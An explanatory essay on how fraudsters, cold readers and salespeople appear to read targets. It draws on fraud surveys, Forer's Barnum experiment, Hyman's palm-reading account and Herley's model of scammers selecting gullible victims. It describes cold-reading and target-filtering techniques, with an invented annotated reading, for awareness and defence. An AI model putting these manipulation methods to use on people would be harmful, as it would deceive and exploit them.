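# What Con Artists, High-Pressure Sales and Fraud Teach About Facing a Persuader Who Reads You Better Than You Read It

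## What does it mean for a persuader to read you better than you read them?

Fraud is the taking of money or property by deception. Con artists win a stranger's confidence to steal from them, telephone and online scammers do much the same at a distance, and high-pressure sellers use some of the same methods to sell real goods and services. Psychologists, criminologists, economists and lawyers have studied these trades. A target is anyone a persuader tries to influence, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and a victim is a target who has lost money or something else of value to fraud. In most of these trades, the persuader predicts the target's beliefs, wants and reactions much better than the target predicts the persuader's. We can call this gap asymmetric modelling.

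A small American case from 2025 shows how a persuader can gain this advantage. One of the 20 interviews behind Gallup's survey report *United States of Scams* (2026) was with a woman in her forties who had posted that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a second person, supposedly at an emergency veterinary clinic, who said the clinic had her cat and that the surgery and everything else would cost about $780. After she had waited a long time, her husband called the city police, who told him it was a scam.

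When the phone rang, the caller knew that she had lost two cats and would be hoping for such a call, while she knew nothing about the caller. The callers staged the transfer to the clinic, but she took it as evidence, since a real sheriff's office might well pass a pet owner on to a vet. When they named a price for the surgery, she had little way of telling whether it was reasonable, so she asked questions. A woman whom Gallup describes in the same words, presumably the same person, recalled that "their answers were slowly getting rid of any doubt I had." Her questions showed the callers what still bothered her, and she learned nothing true from their answers. Her husband was the first to get an independent fact, by ringing somebody the callers had not chosen.

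### Four parts of the advantage

The callers could tell a little of what she was thinking, but most of their advantage came from other sources. It helps to split their advantage into four parts.

People usually have in mind what the persuader knows about this particular target. Here that was one public post. A persuader may know much more, as in a long con that collects months of confidences, but may also know less than it seems. Andy Reed, who heads behavioural economics research at the investment company Vanguard, panicked when he received a threatening email containing a photograph of his own home. According to the Star-Telegram's *Vanguard drops chilling scam warning for every investor*, he later recognised it as a mass-market scam built from publicly available data. The sender may have known nothing about him beyond his addresses. Cold readers use general statements and guesses to make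 strangers feel known with even less information.

The second part is practice on many earlier targets. Someone who has made the missing-pet call a few hundred times has heard most of the questions that owners ask, and knows which answers settle them. This is knowledge of owners in general, like an insurer's knowledge of drivers of a certain age, and it requires no insight into the woman on the line. The scale of the trade makes such practice easy to get. According to Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (the audit agency of the US Congress), criminal organisations use thousands of scammers, some of them in foreign call centres. Targets get practice too, in a sense. In Gallup's survey, 41 percent of US adults reported a scam attempt every day, and AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026)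 put the share higher. But these are attempts that people suspected, and the one that eventually works on somebody will probably not resemble them.

The third part is control of the setting. The persuader picks the channel and the moment, decides who else takes part, and supplies most of the evidence in view. One of Gallup's interviewees found a rental listing online, went to an appointment at the house, and filled in paperwork through what appeared to be an ordinary document-signing portal. She paid a first month's rent of $1,250 and then two more months. She had checked a good deal, but the scammer had set up the things she checked. In half the scams in the survey, the scammer used two or more methods of communication. Some of the costliest frauds start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, after which people move money to "protect" it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026),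 the main US consumer-protection agency, notes that the victim's available funds are often the only limit on the loss. Someone who believes their account is under attack will think it prudent to act fast, as a great many people would in that setting.

Finally, persuaders conceal their own aims. The woman with the cats was trying to predict how a vet would behave, and she may have done so quite well, but there was no vet. In the Gallup survey, scammers most often posed as tech support workers (19 percent of scams), bank or credit union employees (15 percent), people in government, politics or law enforcement (14 percent) and financial advisers (13 percent). People have sensible expectations of all these roles, and a scammer who assumes one can use those expectations against them.

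Only knowledge of the particular target is mind-reading in the ordinary sense. The other three advantages can produce a large gap even when the persuader has never heard of the target before dialling, and concealment does so only by making the target's picture of the persuader less accurate. As a defence, posting less about oneself removes some of the persuader's knowledge of the target but leaves the other three advantages intact. A phone call to an independently chosen number, like the husband's, counters both the setting and the concealment but doesn't change what the persuader knows.

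### Where selling becomes fraud

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It can be honest, as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking. Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, through a lie, a staged scene or an omission.

Manipulation is harder to define. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Most of the cases here fit a working definition of manipulation as influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgement instead of giving them reasons or evidence to weigh. On this definition, a person can manipulate using only true statements. For example, a seller who really does plan to withdraw an offer at midnight can manipulate a tired couple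 by mentioning the deadline every ten minutes.

Fraud is deception for gain. Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola, in their chapter on investment fraud in Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus's *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (2017), adopt a definition in which the fraudster "knowingly misleads an investor using false information for the purpose of monetary gain." High-pressure selling pushes for an immediate yes through deadlines, persistence and emotion. The product is usually real, and much of this selling is lawful. Unlike the cat owner, the buyer at least knows that the other person is trying to make a sale, even if the commission and the lowest acceptable price stay hidden.

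Persuasion becomes fraud or deception, roughly, when it includes a false statement of fact that matters to the decision. "The best mattress in town" is sales talk that courts do not treat as a factual promise, but "Only two left" is a false statement of fact if the warehouse is full. A buyer who sues for fraud under American common law generally must show that the seller knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, that the seller meant the buyer to rely on it, and that the buyer reasonably did and suffered a loss as a result. The FTC has less to prove. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns a point that matters to their choice, even if the agency cannot show intent.

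A seller with a real product can still be on the wrong side of this line. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, includes tech-support cases in which the agency alleged that two companies, Restoro and Reimage, used deceptive calls and pop-up messages about computer problems to sell repair services that people did not need. In April 2026 the agency filed a complaint against Innovative Partners, alleging that its operators posed as the government and as large insurers to sell health plans without the promised coverage. The alleged lies concerned the buyer's need in the first case, and both the seller's identity and the product in the second. The rest of such a pitch probably looks like ordinary hard selling to the person on the phone.

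### Why targets read persuaders badly

People mostly do not notice when somebody is lying to them. In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that this is because people normally believe what others tell them, and consider that it might be false only when something makes them suspicious. His triggers for suspicion include an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest-looking manner, a story that is incoherent or does not fit known facts, and a warning from a third party.

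Judged against this list, the missing-cat call looks well designed, or refined through repeated use. A sheriff's department has no obvious motive to lie about a cat. The story fitted what the woman already knew, and the callers had an answer for everything, which kept it coherent. The only item left on the list was the third party, who came too late.

Believing people by default is reasonable. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. About 60 percent reported no lies, and roughly 5 percent accounted for nearly half of the lies. People may not report their own lying accurately, but if the pattern is roughly right, a person who believes everybody will be correct nearly all the time and will be harmed mainly in the rare encounter with someone who lies for a living.

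Once people become suspicious, they are also poor at judging whether someone is lying. The standard figures come from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) covering 24,483 judges without special aids or training. In the typical experiment, people watch or listen to statements, about half of them lies, and judge which are true. Judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

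Suppose lies are rarer, say 50 in every 1,000 statements. With the same accuracy, the average judge would flag about 24 of the lies and about 370 of the 950 true statements. Only 6 percent of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 5 percent of statements picked at random. A feeling that someone is lying or being honest, based on their manner alone, is very nearly worthless as evidence.

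Later work has qualified this picture without overturning it. Maria Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) concluded that people fail less because they watch for the wrong signs than because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. Chris Street's *ALIED* (2015) disputes the idea of a default, arguing that people make an informed guess from whatever they know of the situation, and guess "honest" because honesty is usually the better bet. His theory and the default theory predict similar behaviour towards a plausible stranger. Blair, Levine and Shaw's *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010) poses a more practical challenge. Judges given relevant background knowledge to check a speaker's claims against reached an average accuracy of 75 percent, compared with 57 percent in the comparison groups. The 54 percent figure therefore applies to judging people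 with little to go on except what they say and how they say it.

This makes control of the setting look more important than skill at lying. If people catch lies mainly by comparing them with facts they already know, a fraudster without a good poker face can still succeed by choosing a subject the target knows little about (emergency surgery on cats, cryptocurrency, the procedures of a bank's fraud department) and supplying the background.

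### How much fraud there is

US consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony of March 2026. The agency has since called that total the highest on record, about 25 percent above the year before. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of it. Imposter scams were reported most often, with over a million reports and more than $3.5 billion in losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI put losses to online fraud at $17.7 billion for the same year. The two totals should not be added together because the data overlap, according to AARP (2026), the organisation for older Americans.

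These totals count only complaints, and most victims do not complain to the government. Surveys of the public produce larger numbers. Gallup questioned 5,173 adults and found that 6 percent had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, which scales up to about 15 million people and at least $68 billion. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578, so a small number of very large losses accounts for much of the total. Only 13 percent of the scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among respondents who said the victim had not reported the scam, 75 percent said one factor was that reporting would not get the money back, and 58 percent said one was being unsure where to report.

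The surveys also disagree with each other. FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Financial Fraud?* (2026), from the educational arm of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, found a yearly victimisation rate of 14 percent, more than double Gallup's. (Its respondents guessed 46 percent on average.) Kieffer and Mottola, in Mitchell and colleagues, attribute such gaps to differences in definitions of fraud, types of fraud, populations and methods, and the US government has no common definition of a scam. Gallup counted identity theft and card fraud only when someone had deceived the victim. It found that 24 percent of people had lost money to a scam at some time in their adult lives, which is hard to reconcile with 14 percent every year unless the FINRA Foundation was counting more kinds of fraud or the same people lose repeatedly.

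Estimates of the "true" loss should be treated with more caution than they usually are in headlines. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1, reasoning that about 14 percent of victims report to law enforcement. But the multiplier should be based on the share of dollars reported. In Gallup's data, people reported 3 percent of losses under $125 to federal authorities and 20 percent of losses of $2,000 or more. If larger losses are more likely to be reported, official totals include a larger share of the money than of the cases, and 7.1 is too high. Consistent with this, the FTC's $16 billion is a little under a quarter of Gallup's $68 billion, although only about one case in eight reached a federal agency.

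Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC (2025) estimated losses of between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. It attributed the wide range to how little is known about underreporting, particularly when losses are high.

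## How can a stranger seem to know all about you?

Cold reading is making strangers believe you know them by using general statements, guesses and their own reactions. Palm readers, astrologers, tarot readers and mediums (people who claim to pass on messages from the dead) use it, some without realising it. The callers with the missing-cat story had read a post, but a cold reader can start with no information about a client and still convince her that he understands her deeply.

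The best-known account comes from Ray Hyman, who read palms for money as a teenager and later taught psychology at Harvard and the University of Oregon. In *Cold Reading* (1977), he recalls that he did not believe in palmistry when he started, but pretended to because it helped him sell it. After a few years of clients confirming what he told them, he believed it. He was surprised how often they confirmed even concrete claims. For example, he explains in his *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop* (2012) that in palmistry, a break one-third of the way across the head line means a serious condition of the head or brain at around the age of 30.

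Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist (a stage performer who appears to read minds), suggested that Hyman tell clients the opposite of what the lines on their palms indicated. Clients liked these readings just as much. Hyman tried this on only a few people, and he could observe only whether they were satisfied. But if his success had depended on the lines, reading them backwards should have ruined it. He gave up journalism for psychology, hoping to find out what it did depend on.

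### The steps of a reading

A reader begins by setting the client's expectations. Hyman advises readers to be modest about their powers, use a prop such as a palm or a pack of cards, and ask for the client's help. The reader tells the client that he may not convey every meaning exactly, so she must translate what he says into the terms of her own life. Hyman considers this request his most important advice. It excuses every miss and prompts the client to search her memory for something that fits.

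The reader next gives a stock description of the client's character that would suit nearly anybody. Some readers memorise several, such as one for young single women and one for pensioners. The readers Hyman describes assume that people come because of love, money or health, unless they are just curious or want to make trouble. They mention each subject in general terms and watch for the one that catches the client's interest.

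In *An Overview of Cold Reading Strategies* (2013), Chris Roe and Elizabeth Roxburgh describe filming Michael Anderson as he gave readings to three volunteers. Anderson had worked in Britain as a psychic reader for over 15 years, using ordinary methods. When one sitter reacted coolly to the mention of a holiday, he changed it to a day out with friends. When another showed great interest, he made it a trip outside Europe, possibly with a camel ride round the pyramids. Neither woman could know what he would have said if she had reacted differently.

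The reader also fishes for facts. He phrases a guess so that it sounds like a statement but the client answers it like a question, usually adding something of her own. Then he changes the subject, and some minutes later he presents what she added as an insight. Clients can lose track of who said what. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked 75 percent of the time. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said a word, and she praised the reader for telling her what she had told the reader.

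Hyman attributes most of the effect to the client's effort to make sense of what she hears, as listeners do in any conversation. Roe and Roxburgh repeat an example from the magician James Randi. On a Canadian television show, a psychic said she was seeing the month of January, and that there had to be "something strong" between the person and January. The host later remembered her as having worked out that his birthday was in January.

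In an experiment that Hyman recounts, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel removed the reader's skill. People explained a serious personal problem and then asked a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The counsellor answered from a table of random numbers, yet the typical subject was sure the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

### Descriptions that fit nearly everyone

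A Barnum statement is a description so general that most people accept it as true of themselves in particular. The name refers to the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. Bertram Forer reported the classic experiment in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). The 39 students in his introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about topics such as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody would see a neighbour's copy.

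The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, 18 gave it a 4 and five gave it less, for an average of 4.26. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Agreement varied by statement, with 38 students agreeing that they had "a tendency to be critical" of themselves but only 12 agreeing that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

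More worryingly, only one student rated the questionnaire below 4, and the ratings were not significantly related to how many of the sketch's statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements, gave the sketch a 2, and still gave the questionnaire a 4. Someone can apparently be wrong about people quite often without their losing confidence in the method. When Forer asked the students three weeks later to recall their ratings, half of the 16 who had given the sketch a perfect score remembered giving a lower one.

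Forer had no comparison group, but the psychologist C. R. Snyder used one in a 1974 experiment that Hyman describes in his manual. Snyder gave people a general horoscope and asked them to rate its fit from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.24 among people who believed it was generally true of everyone, 3.76 among those who believed it was based on their year and month of birth, and 4.38 among those who believed it was based on the day as well. People found the text a fairly good fit even when they thought it was generic, and believing it had been prepared for them raised the rating by up to about a point.

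*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed several dozen such studies. Most confirmed that a "for you" label raises acceptance, and that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. The reader's status seems to matter less than Hyman supposed. In one comparison, students who admitted they were beginners tested their friends and got an average rating of 4.05, against 4.38 for a professional psychologist. The experimenters treated the two ratings as equal acceptance. Status made a clearer difference when the description was unflattering.

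Dickson and Kelly object to calling the subjects gullible, since people accept many Barnum statements because they are true. When researchers asked students whether the description would fit a classmate equally well, the students saw that it would. They might not have thought of this unprompted, and what people believe about the source probably affects whether they do. In an experiment Hyman ran with his students at Harvard, people who thought a sketch came from an astrologer agreed with its statements but dismissed them as general enough to fit anyone. People who thought the same sketch came from the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile" believed it described them uniquely.

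### An annotated reading

Ian Rowland, a British magician who teaches cold reading, goes well beyond Barnum statements. He lists about 38 techniques in *Cold Reading Techniques*. Some address the client's character, facts and events, or the future, and others extract information without the client noticing. In one, which he calls the rainbow ruse, the cold reader credits the client with both a trait and its opposite. In another, the cold reader mentions a childhood talent, probably something artistic, that showed promise but came to nothing.

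A set of class notes on Rowland's *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading* lists several more techniques. A Jacques statement describes the usual worries of the client's age group. A fuzzy fact is vague enough for the client to fill in the details, such as a connection with a cold or possibly warm climate. A question phrased in the negative lets the cold reader claim to have been right however the client answers. For claims that fail, Rowland teaches "revisions", the simplest of which is to say the event is still to come.

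In the following invented reading, the client is a woman of about forty, and the reader knows nothing else about her.

| What the reader says | How the client responds | What the reader knew, guessed or was told |
|---|---|---|
| "You're generous with people, though now and then you put yourself first." | She nods. | Knew nothing. This is a rainbow ruse, and nearly everyone would nod. |
| "You sometimes wonder what became of the plans you had at twenty." | She laughs and says that she does. | Guessed from her age, with a Jacques statement. |
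| "You don't work with children, do you?" | She says that she is a teaching assistant. | Did not know. The reader replies "Yes, I thought so", and would have said "No, I thought not" to an accountant. |
| "There's been a change at work recently." | She says that there hasn't. | Guessed, and guessed wrong. |
| "Then it's still on its way, so watch out for it." | She says that the school may cut her hours. | Rescued the miss with a revision, and she told him about the hours. |
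| Ten minutes later: "You're worried about money, and it goes back to the school." | She asks how he could possibly know that. | Was told about the school and the hours, and inferred the worry. |

The reader does this without watching her face, and he could do most of it by telephone. Hyman gives considerable weight to eye movements and posture, but Rowland doesn't think body language is important and treats fishing as one small part of the explanation, according to PaperBackSwap's page on *The Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*. Roe and Roxburgh also suspect that the manuals overstate the use of the subtler cues.

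### Clever guesses and advance research

Some readers work out true things about a client from her appearance. Hyman retells the magician John Mulholland's story of a woman of around thirty who visited a character reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and a brand of shoes advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader inferred that her husband had recently died and left her penniless, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He then concluded, correctly, that a man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon.

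This is real inference, and it would count as knowledge of the particular client. But the story survived because the reader was right. If each of four such inferences had a 70 percent chance of being correct when the earlier ones were correct, all four would be correct about one time in four (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The other readings would contain at least one mistake, and people are less likely to retell those.

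Knowledge of the population is more dependable. Hyman recommends studying polls and statistical abstracts, because a client's age, education, home region and parents' religion predict many of her opinions. Facts that seem unique to one person can also be fairly common. Roe and Roxburgh cite psychologist Susan Blackmore's survey of Daily Telegraph readers, in which almost a third agreed with each of several statements, including that they had a scar on the left knee, that they owned a cat, and that they were one of three children. If a reader tries six unrelated facts of this sort, each true of 30 percent of people, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent.

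Blackmore had suspected that such hits impress people because they underestimate how common the facts are. But her respondents thought the statements were more likely to be true of other people than of themselves. So such hits may impress people for some other reason, perhaps because they never consider the odds.

Hot reading uses information the reader gathered beforehand. An assistant may search the coat a client leaves in the waiting room. One manual that Roe and Roxburgh quote advises a reader visiting someone's home to ask for a glass of water to get a look at the kitchen calendar, and to check the medicine chest if possible. Mediums have exchanged files, which they call "poems", on their regular sitters. Social media has made this much easier, and the missing-cat callers were in effect doing a hot reading from a single post. A sitter cannot easily tell the methods apart, since a skilled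 reader mixes researched facts with general statements and guesses.

### How accurate are readers under test?

A client's verdict is nearly useless as a measure of accuracy if she decides what counts as a hit. Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) made this objection to the best-known modern tests of mediums, by Gary Schwartz's group at the University of Arizona. In one test, a sitter rated 82 percent of the mediums' statements as "definitely correct". Wiseman and O'Keeffe argued that her judgement could have been biased and that the control group was unsuitable. Forer's students accepted 78 percent of a text that he had not written for any of them. A high score alone therefore proves little, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because a medium's statements may be more specific than Forer's.

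A better test keeps sitters from knowing which statements were meant for them. If a reader has real knowledge of a sitter, she should rate her own reading above the readings intended for other people. O'Keeffe and Wiseman tried several professional mediums under controlled conditions in *Testing alleged mediumship* (2005) and found no support for genuine mediumistic ability. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that some of the statements got high ratings from sitters regardless of whom the medium had intended them for, and that these tended to be general. (It adds that a majority of people agree with the item about the scarred knee, which is hard to square with Blackmore's survey.)

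Researchers who take mediums more seriously accept the need for such precautions. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Mental Mediumship Research* quotes Julie Beischel, who wants the medium, the rater and the experimenter all kept ignorant in this way, but also wants conditions that suit the medium. A believer can therefore blame a negative result on the setting. Some psychics never submit to a proper test. The parapsychologist Robert Morris could reach no conclusion about Christian Dion, a popular London radio psychic, because, according to Hyman, Dion would agree only to tests that nobody could evaluate scientifically.

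Cold reading has its own weaknesses as an explanation. In the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, Roe complains that sceptics use the term loosely and overestimate what the basic techniques can achieve. This seems fair. A stock description works on a client behind a screen, but it won't produce her brother's name. Someone who attributes a correct name to cold reading owes an account of how the reader got it, whether by fishing, by advance research or by reeling off names until one fitted. (One medium got through 72 first names in a single show, by one observer's count.)

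Roe also finds little evidence for the common claim that clients remember the correct guesses and forget the wrong ones. Hyman's tea-leaf client forgot that she had supplied the information herself, which is a different kind of forgetting, and her case is a single anecdote.

### Being understood and feeling understood

A reader actually knows a client to the extent that he can say or predict things about her that would not fit someone else of her age and background equally well. His apparent knowledge is whatever she believes he knows. Forer's students, for example, felt that he understood them, although he had used none of their answers.

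People can also fail to recognize a description written specifically about them. In a 1955 study by Norman Sundberg that Hyman describes, 44 students each received a fake, general sketch along with one that two experienced psychologists had written from their results on a standard personality test. Asked which described them better, 26 chose the fake. That is close enough to half to be chance, so we can't conclude that people prefer fakes. But if the psychologists' sketches were more accurate, the students could not tell.

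Feeling understood may be valuable in itself. Roe cites a study in which paying clients rated readings by anonymous, distant psychics as a more valuable source of counselling than orthodox psychological techniques. Hyman saw the same appeal in Joseph Weizenbaum's computer program Doctor, which returned people's typed remarks as questions. Hyman called it a primitive cold reader. Most of this is harmless, or at worst costs people the fee.

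Appearing to know about someone helps a manipulator learn real facts about them. Hyman notes that once a client believes the reader knows one thing he could not have learned by normal means, she assumes he knows everything and typically starts to confide in him. She sees no point in hiding what she thinks he already knows. An hour later he may know about the debts, the divorce and the son who never phones, because she has told him. A fraudster can then use this information against her, and she may not remember giving it to him.

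## Do manipulators read people, or find the ones who will respond?

A manipulator may succeed without understanding his target. He may have approached many people and spent his time on the few who responded well, which we can call filtering. Or he may have followed a script, a prepared sequence of lines and replies that he or his predecessors refined on earlier targets. A stock script could explain why Hyman's palm readings worked just as well in reverse.

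If success depends on reading individuals, a skilled persuader should know more about a target than he could guess from her age and circumstances, and he should beat a beginner who has the same script and list of names. If it depends on filtering for people who will respond, most approaches should fail early, and the ones that continue should succeed fairly often. If it depends on the script, a beginner who can follow it should do nearly as well as a veteran. A single fraud can use all three, so we should ask how much each contributes and at what stage.

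### Why an absurd story can be good business

In an advance-fee fraud, someone promises the target a large sum and then asks for smaller payments to release it. The best-known version is an email offering a share of a corrupt official's millions. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley looked at a website that catalogues such emails. Fifty-one percent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named a different West African country. This is odd, because many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and a fraudster who is making up the story could name any country.

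Herley's answer starts from costs. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a correspondence that takes up somebody's working time, and many people who reply back out before paying. He calls a target viable if pursuing them ends in a profit. Let G be the net gain from a viable target, C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, and p the chance that a particular person is viable. The expected return from pursuing that person is

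pG − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pG is greater than C − pC, or equivalently when p(G + C) is greater than C. So the fraudster should pursue someone only if

p > C/(G + C)

If 1 percent of people are viable targets, pursuing everyone makes money only when a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A fraudster has one million contacts, of whom 100 are viable, and G is $2,000. When C is $20, the threshold is 20/2,020, or just under 1 percent. A contact picked at random has a 0.01 percent chance of being viable, about a hundredth of the threshold.

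| Whom the fraudster pursues | Cost of each failure | Gain from viable targets | Cost of the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $20 | $200,000 | $19,998,000 | Loses about $19.8 million |
| Half the viable targets and 1 in 100 of the rest | $20 | $100,000 | About $200,000 | Loses about $100,000 |
| Half the viable targets and 1 in 10,000 of the rest | $20 | $100,000 | About $2,000 | Earns about $98,000 |
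| Everyone | $0.10 | $200,000 | About $100,000 | Earns about $100,000 |

The filter in the third row excludes 50 people who would have paid, but the fraudster still does far better than by pursuing everyone at the same cost. The filter has to be very strict. In the second row, it removes 99 percent of the hopeless cases, and the business still loses money because there were so many to begin with.

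Herley proposes that the wording of the email filters the recipients. People who have seen the story before delete it. Others look it up or mention it to a sensible relative. Anyone who replies anyway is much more likely than average to end up paying. A more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from viable targets, but it would also attract many people who become suspicious after using up hours of the fraudster's time. The fraudster doesn't need to know anything about the recipients beforehand, because the likely victims identify themselves by replying.

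This reasoning depends heavily on C. When C is 10 cents, pursuing everyone earns about as much as using the strict filter, and when C is lower, it earns more. Ordinary spam costs almost nothing, so a spammer has little reason to hold back. *The gift of the gab* (2019) describes the other extreme, where a criminal may spend thousands of dollars' worth of time on one company's chief financial officer in the hope of stealing several hundred thousand. Many frauds that reach ordinary people, such as fake rental listings, fall between the two.

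### How far to trust the model

Herley shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that fraudsters use one for that reason. He did not test the model on data about victims. His sample probably underrepresents the more believable scam emails, because it comes from a catalogue of emails that people recognised as scams. Fraudsters may also mention Nigeria simply because they copy one another's emails. But if senders of emails that filter badly go broke, the emails that remain in use will filter well even if nobody designed them to.

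Choosing targets by studying them is harder for a fraudster. Herley points out that when viable targets are rare, only an accurate filter makes the fraud profitable, but building one requires many examples of viable targets. Bad luck can also end the fraud early, since someone with $10,000 who spends $20 on each approach and succeeds once in a thousand times has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before the first success. An email that gets people to select themselves avoids some of this difficulty because the sender never has to work out what a viable target looks like.

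Herley describes the people who reply as the most gullible, and some fraudsters agree. *Seeing Beyond the Surface, Understanding and Tracking Fraudulent Cyber Activities* (2010) quotes an answer from interviews in Nigerian cybercafés: "if you are gullible, then you become a victim." Fraudsters have an obvious motive to believe this. Flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post with the same title as Herley's paper, presents the opposite view. It cites a linguistic analyst's claim that the victims were primarily well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and lawyers. Neither source includes a count of victims.

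Whether manipulators read people or find the ones who will respond, a viable target must have money, be willing to send it, and have nobody who will stop the payment. A surgeon who has savings, has never seen a scam email before and tells nobody when one arrives may be a better prospect than a more trusting person whose daughter handles the bank account.

A fraudster can also filter without an absurd story. The callers in the missing-cat case told a very believable one, but the woman's post had already identified her as someone likely to listen, and a few minutes on the phone would show whether she was worth pursuing. So a plausible pitch is not evidence against filtering, because the filtering may have happened earlier.

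One defence follows from the model. Scambaiters answer these emails to waste the sender's time, and Herley notes that each reply makes viable targets a smaller share of those who respond. In the invented example, about 4,900 scambaiters, each costing the sender $20, would wipe out the $98,000 profit.

### Honest sellers also choose whom to pursue

Salespeople face a similar decision. According to the American Marketing Association's *Why Salespeople Avoid Big Whale Sales Opportunities* (2021), they weigh the expected benefit of a deal against the time and effort, and allow for the chance that the customer never buys, rather than simply chasing the largest deals.

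Some shop salespeople drop unpromising customers. Cron, Alavi and colleagues, in *No conversion, no conversation*, found that this practice raised sales when the shop was busy and when the salespeople were experienced professionals good at gauging who would buy. The benefit was smaller when few customers were coming in and colleagues were doing the same thing. We would expect this from the rule, because much of what a seller loses by talking to someone who won't buy is the chance to serve another customer, and in an empty shop there is no other customer to serve.

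Salespeople probably don't filter out unlikely buyers as well as they could. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the first 60 seconds of a recorded sales call are enough to predict failure quite well, and a model trained on such calls stopped sooner than the salespeople did.

### How well do salespeople read customers?

Selling is a good place to study skill at reading individuals, since researchers can observe it openly and sellers have a financial stake in it. In *The Importance of Starting Right*, Hall, Ahearne and Sujan (2015) studied 48 salespeople, paid mostly by commission, at 15 branches of an American mattress retailer. The shops had glass fronts, so a seller could watch customers park and walk in. Before the two had spoken, the customer ranked six considerations by importance, and the seller guessed that ranking. The considerations were brand, feel, price,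 financing, returns and quality of service. The researchers collected 330 pairs of rankings, all from first meetings.

They scored each guess by how far it put the six items from their true positions, with 18 points for a perfect match. Random rankings averaged 6.34 points, and the sellers scored 2.76 points higher. The sellers beat chance but still misplaced each item by about one and a half positions on average, compared with just under two for a random guess.

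Even this may overstate how well the sellers read individuals. Suppose most mattress shoppers care more about feel and price than about brand. A seller who guessed that same ranking for every customer would do better than chance. Hall and colleagues checked that the sellers varied their guesses, but did not report how much better those guesses were than one good guess about the average customer. That comparison would show how much of the sellers' accuracy came from reading each customer rather than from knowing what customers usually want.

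Each additional point of accuracy was associated with roughly 26 percent higher odds of a sale, partly because more accurate sellers began by showing a more suitable mattress. Accuracy after the conversation also mattered, and sellers who started with a good guess but abandoned it as they talked sold less. These are correlations, and customers with ordinary tastes may be both easier to guess and easier to satisfy.

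The sellers also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely each customer was to buy that day, which is the judgement a fraudster would most like to make well. Slightly more than half the customers bought a mattress, so purchases varied enough to test the estimates. In an analysis that included both the sellers' and the customers' estimates, along with the accuracy scores, the customers' estimates significantly predicted who bought, but the sellers' did not. The sellers may have picked up on some of what the customers already knew about themselves, but their estimates did not detectably improve the prediction beyond that.

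Accurate first guesses seem to come more from familiarity than from insight. Each year of experience at the firm added about 0.2 points to a seller's accuracy, while being the same sex as the customer added 1.3, about as much as six years of experience. Sharing the customer's ethnicity added almost a point. More empathetic sellers were also more accurate. Hall and colleagues interpret first impressions as pattern matching, in which the seller very quickly connects a new customer's clothing, posture and expression with customers he has met before.

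Salespeople can also misjudge people they know well. *Know Your Customer*, by Mullins, Ahearne and colleagues, compared salespeople's views of their customer relationships with the customers' own views. Salespeople who were more confident in their abilities overrated the relationships. A persuader's confidence that he can read people is therefore weak evidence that he can.

### Adapting without much insight

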